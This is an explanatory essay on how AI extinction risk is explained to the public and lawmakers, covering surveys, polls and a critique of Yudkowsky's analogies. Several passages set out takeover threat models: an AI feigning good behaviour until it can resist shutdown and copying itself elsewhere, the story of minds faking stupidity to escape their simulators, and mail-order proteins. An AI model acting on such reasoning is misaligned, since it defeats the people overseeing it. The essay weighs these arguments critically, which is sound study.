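# Explaining AI extinction risk to the public and to policymakers: analogies, the psychology of unlikely catastrophe, and campaigns

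## What researchers, the public and lawmakers believe about AI catastrophe

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. The idea has long appeared in science fiction, but as a practical worry it dates mostly from the early 2000s, when a handful of writers and philosophers outside the AI industry began to argue that the risk was real. By 2026, prominent AI scientists, staff and heads of AI companies, and members of several legislatures also took it seriously. Well-informed critics considered the danger remote, the argument bad, or the subject a distraction from harm that AI already does. For about two decades, people who take the risk seriously have used analogies, open letters, books, scenarios and private briefings to explain it to people who don't share their background.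 How well they explain it is a separate question from whether they are right, and a listener may understand the case and remain unpersuaded.

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People could lose control of a system well short of superintelligence, and they could survive losing control, so neither term means extinction.

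The argument that AI is dangerous goes roughly as follows. Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well on a set of tasks, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. It may therefore score well while aiming at something its developers did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to achieve after being shut down, so a capable system with a slightly wrong aim has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If it were also far better than people at planning, persuasion and science, they might be unable to stop it, and it could kill them without hating them, by using what they need to live for something else. Critics object to each step. Some doubt that training produces anything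 as definite as an aim, some doubt that intelligence alone gives a system so much power over the physical world, and some expect companies to withdraw systems that misbehave long before they could do that much harm.

### Researchers, forecasters and company staff

The best-known survey of AI researchers on this question dates from late 2023, when AI Impacts, a small research group, wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of those contacted, 2,778 replied, or about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median estimate was 5% and the mean about 16%, because a minority gave very high probabilities while many gave answers near zero.

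A different random group of the same researchers answered a narrower question, about the chance that human inability to control future AI systems would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause disaster, so it cannot be more likely than AI disaster overall, and the difference came from the wording. The researchers are experts in building AI, not in forecasting its consequences, so it seems fair to treat their figures as a sign that many of them take the possibility seriously rather than as measurements.

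Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a good place to see where a number like 5% can come from. Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build it (80%);
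- making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%);
- some unsafe systems seek power on a damaging scale (65%);
- this ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered (40%);
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Somebody who agrees with Carlsmith on four of the claims but gives 80% to the two he puts at 40% arrives at about 21%. Two researchers can therefore agree on most of the claims and still differ fourfold in their final estimates, which partly explains why arguments among specialists have not produced agreement. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to above 10%.

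Professional forecasters have tended to be less worried. The best of them are usually called superforecasters. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines the term, most earned it by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and specialists debate extinction risks for months. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3%. The discussion had barely changed either group's views.

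The Forecasting Research Institute has since turned to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results from April and May 2026, which cover the size and speed of AI's effects but not extinction. Panelists considered an AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and if so expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would rank with that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Many experts expect AI's effects to be enormous without expecting them to be terrible. In the survey,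 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

These forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is progressing. The survey asked all three groups to forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete reliably by the end of 2026. Each group's median forecast was between three and four hours. One model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

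People inside the AI companies expect faster progress than any other group in this section. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff of the AI company Anthropic with US adults. The samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, polled in August 2026, according to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Both groups saw today's AI in much the same way, but 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, and 5% of US workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then.

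The report's key findings concern capabilities and work, so most of the evidence on what staff believe about extinction comes from individuals who speak out. One senior safety researcher at a leading company publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). People who volunteer such figures are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

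### The public

AI experts are much more likely than the American public to expect AI to do good. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. The results, published in April 2025, showed that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's science and society research, discussed these surveys in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, who described the gap between public perception and insiders' optimism as "night and day" in his summary. Much of the public's apprehension comes from fears that AI will degrade human abilities and that people cannot control it.

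The size of that gap depends on which members of the public are surveyed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect over 20 years, far more than in Pew's sample, while the two sets of experts differed by less than two points. The panel's public members answer questions about AI repeatedly, which may make them unusual.

The most striking poll result on extinction before the autumn of 2026 came from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), which surveyed 1,770 US adults between October 23 and 27, 2025. The poll asked how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding. The other 47% answered not very likely or not likely at all.

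That result deserves some caution. Most questions in the survey have a "not sure" row but this one doesn't, so people with no opinion apparently had to lean one way. The question also set no time limit, and "some point in the future" could mean centuries from now. More telling, a majority called each of the five predictions likely. For example, 61% called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it, so at least roughly a quarter of the sample called both likely. It is possible to reconcile the two, with effort, but a simpler explanation is that many people agree with plausible statements in polls.

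Other wordings give other numbers. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth"; 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov surveyed 1,110 adults in late 2024 the figure was 36%, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported. Then, in September 2026, came a run of public warnings from inside the AI industry, and a burst of polling:

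- Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) carried its figure in the headline, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at about two-thirds.
- The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, had 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
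- In Britain pollsters asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect", the wording of YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026).

The figures of 36%, 53%, 63% and 73% should not be read as a rising trend, because they come from different questions. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 3% could reasonably be concerned about it, call it a realistic prospect, see a moderate risk, and still say that it is unlikely. Repeating the same question gives better evidence of change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026: concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Democrats and Republicans also differ on broader questions. In a poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of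 Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

### Belief, understanding and salience

"The gap" between AI researchers and everyone else is at least three different gaps, and an effort to close one may do nothing to narrow the others.

Disagreement about how likely AI catastrophe is looks larger within each group than between groups. Researchers' estimates range from almost zero to near-certainty, and Americans are split roughly in half. If the October 2025 answers are taken at face value, the typical American is more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher, since the researchers' median estimate of 5% is too low to call "likely". Half the audience of a campaign to convince Americans that AI could be deadly already tells pollsters that it could be.

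Understanding means knowing the researchers' argument, whether or not one accepts it. People can accept the conclusion for reasons that have little to do with that argument, and there are signs that many do. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac University, said respondents to the university's poll were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Someone who imagines AI-designed weapons and someone who imagines a system escaping its developers' control may both agree that AI threatens human survival, but they would probably want different laws.

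Expectations about timing are just as loosely held. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a poll of 2,000 US adults done for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The institute's summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, reports that 49% thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years. Yet the median public member of the forecasting panel did not expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037. The samples differ, but the panel's date is ten years later for a much easier milestone, which suggests that many people are answering such questions for the first time.

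It is unclear whether knowing more about AI makes people more worried. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% overall. But YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, nearly the same as the 41% of everyone else. There is even less evidence about lawmakers, though campaigners who briefed British and Canadian legislators one at a time reported that few had heard the argument about extinction risk before.

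Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. A person can believe that AI may end the world and seldom think about it. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, at 64% overall, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%. AI is also one of several threats that people think could cause human extinction. When YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Surveys that compare AI with all of people's other worries, such as the Seismic Foundation's, measure salience more directly.

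Low salience also shows in behaviour. In the October 2025 poll, 85% of those who had used a chatbot called it helpful. SmarterArticles describes reading a warning about extinction and then, within the hour, asking a chatbot to draft an email. This can be rational, since one person's refusal to use a chatbot would do very little about the risk, and somebody who sees no useful action to take has little reason to keep the subject in mind. Low salience also means that a large majority in a poll gives a legislator only weak evidence of how anyone will vote. The public also wants milder action than its fear alone would suggest. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

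### Inferential distance

Much misunderstanding comes from *inferential distance*, the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could cause extinction, popularised the phrase in 2007. A speaker who has known the intermediate steps for years tends to stop noticing them and state only the conclusion.

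The most common reply to a warning about AI is "We could just switch it off." The listener is right that software runs on machines and that machines have switches. Getting from there to the researchers' conclusion takes several further steps of reasoning.

1. A system at work on a long task can finish it only if it keeps running.
2. A system that plans well will therefore tend to treat a shutdown as one more obstacle to the task. It needs no fear of death and no feelings at all.
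3. If open resistance would make its operators shut it down, then open resistance is a poor plan. Good behaviour until resistance can succeed is a better one.
4. Software can run in several places at once, so by the time anyone reaches for the switch there may be copies elsewhere.

Having a switch therefore does not guarantee being able to use it in time. Someone who hears only "we would not be able to switch it off" has to work out all four steps of the argument alone, and may well dismiss the claim as science fiction.

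Laying out the steps also makes them easier to challenge. Developers might train a system to be indifferent to shutdown, which would break step 2. Good monitoring might catch the deception in step 3. The largest models need specialised hardware, which limits how many places a system could hide in step 4. A long inferential distance therefore gives the listener more to take in and the speaker more chances to be wrong. When a listener is unconvinced, it is hard to tell whether they stopped following the argument at step 2 or found a real flaw in step 3.

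Sometimes people reason in the same way but start from different expectations. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link was very similar among Anthropic staff and US workers. The staff expected far more from AI, and those who use it at work were more than twice as likely as US workers who do to say that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less. A demonstration might therefore persuade people about jobs better than an argument would. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate safely, which is one reason people who warn about it rely so heavily on comparisons.

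### How an analogy works

An analogy makes an argument easier to follow by using reasoning that the listener has already done. It compares a familiar case, the *source*, with the case it is meant to explain, the *target*. It carries over the relations between things rather than the things' own features, a point central to the theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983.

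In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the "gorilla problem" to compare humans' position relative to superintelligent AI with gorillas' position relative to humans. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human choices because humans are more intelligent. Few of the people who cleared the forests had anything against gorillas. The analogy is roughly that the less intelligent party loses its say over its own future, without any malice from the other side.

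If Russell is using the comparison as an illustration, it only has to make the claim clear, which it can do even if the claim is false. The support for the claim comes from elsewhere, such as the steps about training and resources above.

An argument from analogy says that because A came with B in one case, we should expect B in another case that has A. This assumes that A caused B in the first case and that nothing in the second case prevents it. In the gorilla analogy, A is a gap in intelligence and B is loss of control. The first assumption is fairly plausible but not certain, since humans also had language, large societies and thousands of years of accumulated tools. Critics challenge the second assumption because AI developers design and test their systems and discard the versions they dislike, which gorillas did not do with humans.

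A single analogous case can prove only that something is possible. Humans have endangered gorillas without hating them, which disproves the claim that one species can only ruin another out of hatred. But the gorillas' case can't show how likely the same outcome is for us. A defender of the comparison will answer critics that design and testing help only if the tests can catch a system that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. That may be right, but it is a claim about how reliable tests on AI systems are, and facts about gorillas can neither support nor refute it.

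## The eleventh century against the twenty-first

The gorilla problem sets one species against another. One of Yudkowsky's best-known comparisons sets people against their own descendants. On March 29, 2023, more than a thousand people, Elon Musk among them, called in an open letter for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, explained in the magazine TIME the same day why he had not signed. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. If humanity had to face a hostile superhuman intelligence, he wrote, the likely result was a total loss, and he gave three metaphors for it:

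- "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15" (Stockfish is a free chess program that plays far better than any human);
- "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century";
- "Australopithecus trying to fight Homo sapiens" (Australopithecus was a genus of upright apes, with brains about a third the size of ours, that died out around two million years ago).

Yudkowsky put all three in one sentence and didn't explain any of them. He then asked readers to picture "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds". He and Nate Soares returned to the comparison in their 2025 book.

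### What people made of the article

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the subject with Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary. According to The American Presidency Project's transcript, he began with the open letter and asked whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to a blueprint for an AI bill of rights from the previous October and to a "comprehensive process". Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, expected that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She mentioned the process again and ended by thanking him "for the drama". The next reporter, who wanted to ask about an American detained in Russia, apologised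 for "a little more serious topic".

Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter* presented the exchange as comedy, and *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023) also led with the laugh. Nobody in the room heard the comparison, so the laughter doesn't show what they thought of it. Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion without the reasoning or a qualification. Yudkowsky had called everyone's death the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances. Doocy also asked whether the president worried that AI might become self-aware, though the argument doesn't require self-awareness.

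Much of the dispute among readers who already worried about AI was about policy. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers thought he was only being frank about what a serious treaty would involve. Others expected the article to discredit everyone who shared the concern. One of these readers sent it to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but was willing to defer to experts. Another found the article overwrought and noticed missing steps in the argument. Four people are too few to generalise from, but the first friend's question is a good one, and the three comparisons don't help answer it because each assumes that the two sides are already fighting.

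### Who stands for whom

The eleventh century stands for humanity, and the twenty-first for a superintelligence or many copies of one. The thousand years of discoveries between them stand for whatever such an AI could work out that people have not. The fight stands for a conflict between the AI's goals and people's needs. Yudkowsky wants the listener to see that humanity, like the eleventh century, would lose to methods it did not know enough to list beforehand.

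Suppose a commander in 1066 holds a walled town and hears that an army from 2023 is coming. He prepares for better versions of things he knows. A rifle would surprise him, but it does roughly what a bow does, and thick walls are a sensible defense against a better bow. Aircraft would be worse because they can fly over his walls, but he has seen birds and could imagine men flying.

Radio is a different sort of problem. The commander's best hope against a larger army is to stop its parts from coordinating, so he puts riders on every road to catch messengers and posts lookouts for signal fires. They catch nobody and see no fires, yet the two halves of the enemy army arrive at the same hour. The riders did their job, but the plan fails because he assumed, with no reason to doubt it, that a message needs either a messenger or a visible signal. Even if a spy had brought him a captured radio along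 with the manual, he would still lack the idea of an electromagnetic wave.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist who finds the arguments about superintelligence somewhat silly, has a similar example in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk. He imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook to a great alchemist such as Isaac Newton. The alchemist would look first for the philosopher's stone, which turns base metals into gold, and would find that we have the equivalent, though the gold comes out radioactive. We actually use the knowledge to make a metal that can blow up a city with two handfuls. The alchemist would have been right about what was possible without any idea why it would be dangerous. Cegłowski uses the example to argue that we understand minds about as badly as the alchemists understood matter, but it works rather well for Yudkowsky too.

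How much of this applies today depends on how many discoveries as surprising as radio are still to come. People in 1066 had nearly all of physics ahead of them. We know much more physics, and are probably more ignorant about biology, persuasion and the weak points in our own software, so nasty surprises seem likelier there. Yudkowsky's example in TIME needs no new physics. An AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses them to start building more complex things. This scenario is easier to believe than one with unknown forces, but it is also easier to guard against, because laboratories can screen their orders.

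### Predicting the result without the moves

"Tell me exactly how it would beat us" is a natural thing to ask, and the chess comparison shows why a failure to answer isn't very reassuring. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3700 and the human record at 2882. A player whose rating is D points lower than the opponent's should expect to score, per game,

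1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. For the best human ever rated, D is 818 and the expected score is about 0.009, or one point in 112 games. For a ten-year-old rated 1000 it is one point in more than five million games, which is far outside the range where anybody has checked the formula.

Yet the child can't predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could do so reliably could play as well as it does. So we can be nearly certain who will win without being able to predict the moves. Chess is also the only one of Yudkowsky's three contests that has taken place.

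We are so confident about Stockfish because it has played an enormous number of games, under fixed rules, with equal pieces on both sides. We have no such record for humanity against a superintelligence, and the sides would not be equal, because people would start with the factories, the power stations and the armies. Chess players can imitate this by removing some of the stronger side's pieces. In November 2020 Komodo, another program, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after giving up two pawns. An amateur given a rook's head start against Stockfish lost about 20 games in a row before managing a draw. But if Stockfish has only a king, almost anyone who knows how to give checkmate can beat it.

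Skill, then, can make up for a good deal of missing material, but not for any amount, and how much depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right replies can always hold a superintelligence to a draw, because the game leaves no room for better play. A struggle over the real world presumably leaves far more room. I think people who disagree about this comparison should be arguing about whether it leaves enough for skill to overcome the other side's ownership of nearly everything.

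Superhuman players can also have weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows that the program does not understand every position better than every human. It still wins, and an AI might likewise win a struggle for control without being better than people at everything. But a flaw can matter if somebody finds it. During the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky coined the phrase "Kasparov Window" in a commentary carried by the Future of Life Institute. It describes machine play that is partly superhuman but has flaws a person can exploit. After AlphaGo lost a game, he added that the window might be wider than he had thought. In early 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a weakness that another program had found. The first AI that could fight humanity might also be beatable for a while,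 if people survived their early losses.

### When one side thinks faster

Yudkowsky had written a much longer version of the idea in May 2008, a short story called *That Alien Message* that puts the reader on the smarter side.

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second, in a pattern timed for Earth. After a month and a half humanity has received 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. Another picture arrives ten years later, and then another. Physicists can predict nearly all of the fifth picture, because they have worked out that the pictures show objects moving in five-dimensional space. Millennia later, people can make out creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word "rock".

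Humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation run by creatures that are not very intelligent. It decides to escape and to seem stupid in the meantime. People talk the creatures into giving them internet access, break into their computers, read their physics papers, and persuade one of them to mix some vials that arrive by mail. The vials produce tiny machines, which build better machines, and the creatures lose all control over what happens. From the first conversation to the end, this takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the humans.

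That is a speed advantage of about 60 billion to one. At a million to one, which is closer to the figure in TIME, three days would give the faster side about 8,000 years, longer than people have had writing. The story helps show why talking to an AI might be a poor way to supervise it. The creatures believe they are in charge of the conversation, while the other side has generations to consider each reply.

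One critic, discussing a later video version, *That Alien Message The Animation*, calls it "a really bad analogy for AI risk". The critic argues that the people in the story have a whole universe for running computations and experiments, whereas an AI has only the hardware its owners allow it. Nobody could work out how a creature reproduces from a video of it touching a rock, because far too many kinds of biology fit the video. The creatures have also never dealt with anyone before, while a dangerous AI would come after many weaker ones, some of which would have misbehaved and made people wary. A defender in the same discussion agrees that the analogy is poor but considers it a fairly reasonable way to see why a *very* superhuman AI with the wrong aims would be an existential problem.

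I think the hardware objection is the most serious of these. Thinking a million times faster takes a great deal of computing power, and a civilisation of such thinkers takes vastly more. Faster thinking also doesn't make cells divide faster. But the story is unfair to AI on the point about the rock. Today's systems learn from an immense amount of human writing, including textbooks on human biology and psychology, so they don't have to work out what we are like from a few blurry pictures.

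Yudkowsky's stated moral was about evidence. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* investigates that claim. He is right that the theoretical limits are generous, since one bit can at best be expected to halve the remaining possibilities, and four million bits could narrow them enormously. But pictures of an apple can only distinguish between theories that make different predictions about apples. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by something like one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The frames might suggest general relativity to a good enough mathematician, but confirming it would take other measurements, which can be made only as fast as the physical world allows.

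### Do the better minds win?

The twenty-first century would beat the eleventh because it has a thousand more years of accumulated knowledge, the industry to use it, and about eight billion people against perhaps 300 million. Oddly, the modern side doesn't have better minds. A baby born in 1066 and brought up today could learn to use a radio as well as anyone. In the other comparisons, the stronger side wins for different reasons.

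| Comparison | Where the stronger side's advantage comes from | Has the contest happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A child against Stockfish | Better play under fixed rules, with equal pieces | Yes, in effect, very many times |
| The eleventh century against the twenty-first | Knowledge, industry and numbers | No, though societies with smaller gaps have fought |
| Australopithecus against Homo sapiens | Bigger brains, along with language and better tools | No, they lived more than a million years apart |
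| *That Alien Message* | Speed, intelligence and patience | No, it is fiction |

Cegłowski thinks people who worry about AI keep making this mistake, treating intelligence as something inside a single mind when much of it is spread across a civilisation. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* include a brilliant professor, but they can't build a boat. He says Intel's best chip designers, left on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make microchips again.

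The best reply is that Yudkowsky was already comparing civilisations. He asked readers to imagine an alien civilisation rather than one clever machine, and in his 2008 story even the dim creatures have built advanced technology by working at it for tens of millennia. An AI would also start with most of what people have written down, and its copies could divide the work. But it would lack industry. The army from 2023 brings its own tanks and fuel, whereas an AI would at first have to get people to use theirs on its behalf, by persuasion, payment or trickery. This is a real weakness, and defending the comparison depends on scenarios like the mail-order proteins.

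All four comparisons seem to rest on a general rule that the smarter or more advanced side wins. Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since 2008, would want that rule tested. In *Vet Abstractions* he says that educated people trust abstract ideas too much, that informal communities check them less than universities do, and that this is his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He advises collecting examples and seeing which abstract claims hold up in them. The post is itself extremely abstract, as one reader complained, and Hanson does not run the test on AI there. Cegłowski supplies some of the examples such a test would need.

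His best-known counter-example is Stephen Hawking's cat. However brilliant Hawking is, he can't talk an unwilling cat into its carrier, and an AI on a server would also be able only to talk. Einstein had a working body and might still have failed to get the cat in. The example is funny but not very strong. People understand promises, threats and money, and cats don't, so an AI would have far more ways to persuade people than Hawking had to persuade a cat. Hawking could also have asked somebody else to pick the cat up. And people generally decide where cats live, and whether many of them can have kittens.

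The emus are a better case. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns to help struggling farmers. The birds scattered and most got away, but Australia had committed few soldiers and soon gave up. On King Island, north of Tasmania, the local emus died out within a few years of the arrival of sealers and their dogs in the early 1800s. The sealers hunted them for food and weren't trying to wipe them out.

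A reader of The Argument raises the mosquito that carries malaria, which I think is the hardest case for Yudkowsky. People are vastly more intelligent than this mosquito and would be better off without it, but are nowhere near getting rid of it. So the rule is false as stated, and an enormous advantage in intelligence may not be enough for extermination. But I doubt humans would be as hard to exterminate. Mosquitoes last because they are so numerous, breed in days, and need nothing from us except blood. Humans are numerous too, but we breed slowly and depend on harvests, power grids and supply chains that an opponent could locate.

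Yudkowsky would say that collecting cases is the wrong way to settle this. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, part of his 2008 debate with Hanson (later published as a book), he distinguishes grouping things by similarity from reasoning about causes. You might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it, or because you know what it does to nerves, in which case you need no earlier victims. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a related complaint about Hanson's habit of extrapolating from past economic transitions, from which we could learn nothing about whether a single enormous bomb could kill everyone. We usually know when a trend applies because we already understand the causes.

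I find that persuasive as a reply to Hanson, but the comparison still fails. If the case rests on causes, it depends on claims about what AI systems will aim at and what they could do with the resources they have, and the eleventh century gives us no evidence about either.

### Who said there would be a fight?

In Yudkowsky's analogy, the eleventh century fares badly against the twenty-first because the two are fighting, which is his assumption and doesn't come from the history. If the eleventh century asked for *help* instead, the gap in knowledge would be just as large, but the eleventh century would get antibiotics and clean water.

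Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a general case along these lines in 2024. He thinks that people mistake most AI risk analogies for arguments, and that speakers choose them for the feeling they produce. In one of his examples, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compares developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but still maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that a well-treated creature *could* turn on its keeper, but he objects that it gives listeners a detailed picture of how AI will behave without any evidence for it. He expects companies to train AIs on human writing for largely human roles, and to inspect them and select among them as they go, which is very different from meeting an alien or an invading army.

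Several people answered that Barnett used analogies too. He described future AIs as being born into our society and befriending us, which readily brings to mind children, most of whom turn out well. Barnett said he had openly offered the passage as an illustration, not an argument. I think the more useful reply was that an analogy should be judged by the point it is used to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and no one objects that fields and strings differ in other ways. By that standard, the century comparison is a fine way to show that people may not foresee how they would lose, but it is worthless as evidence that an AI would attack.

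Yudkowsky does have reasons for expecting conflict. In TIME he says that an AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. This is a short form of the argument about aims and resources. Cegłowski answers with the example of his old roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. The roommate is a fair warning against assuming that great intelligence always comes with ambition, but he is probably a poor guide to the AI systems that companies will build, because companies train their systems to finish tasks and discard the ones that won't.

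The comparison also takes the size of the gap for granted. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes it in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky expects AI to have a more truly general intelligence than humans do. Pope replies that human learning is already quite general, and that scale and training data explain most of the differences among both brains and AI systems. If that is right, progress might look more like a series of steps between neighbouring decades than a leap of a thousand years, and the eleventh century would have time to adopt some of the newer technology. Yudkowsky satirises people who see little room above them in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a Mr. Humman, who believes that his town's chess club has a top tier and that he is in it. The parable mocks complacency well, but it doesn't show how far an AI could surpass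 human scientists, or how quickly.

### What the comparison does establish

If a superintelligence were far ahead of us and opposed to us, our inability to say how it would win would be no reason to expect it to lose. The commander in 1066, facing a twenty-first-century army, could have found an answer to every threat he knew of and still been wrong about his chances. The analogy answers the common objection that no one can say how an AI would defeat us.

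The comparison can't do more than that, because "you wouldn't see it coming" is equally true of dangers that don't exist. Cegłowski imagines visitors in funny robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO will arrive in two years. You may be unable to refute them and still be right not to join. But he opens the same talk with physicists in 1945 who asked whether an atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. He calls that a legitimate concern, though it must have sounded at least as odd. The physicists could work out the answer from well-understood laws. Nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AI, so a listener who accepts everything the eleventh-century comparison shows may still reasonably put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

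People in the two centuries have the same brains, which looks like the analogy's biggest flaw but is also instructive. A gap large enough to decide a war opened between them simply because people learned things and passed them on. An AI might therefore get far ahead of us without being cleverer than a good human scientist, if a great many copies of it ran quickly for long enough and could get their experiments done.

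## Comparisons for warnings that go unheeded

The commander in 1066 loses because nobody could have told him about radio. Other comparisons are about people who hear a warning and carry on as before, and they have little to do with the machines themselves. Because the danger in each case was real, or was real within the story, these comparisons can help explain how people could ignore a real danger, but they can't help anyone decide whether AI is one.

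### Smoke under the door

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky tried to explain why so many people, including AI researchers, put off thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. He began with a psychology experiment.

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, gave students a questionnaire to fill out and let smoke into the room while they worked. What the students did depended heavily on their company:

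- Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke.
- When three students sat together, none of them in on the experiment, somebody reported it in only three groups out of eight. The other five groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.
- Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% reported it.

If each student in a group of three had behaved as students did alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The actual rate was 38%, according to *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post on the experiment. Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference is very large, and *Counteracting deliberate ignorance of academic bullying and harassment* notes that many studies have since found that the presence of bystanders makes a person less likely to help.

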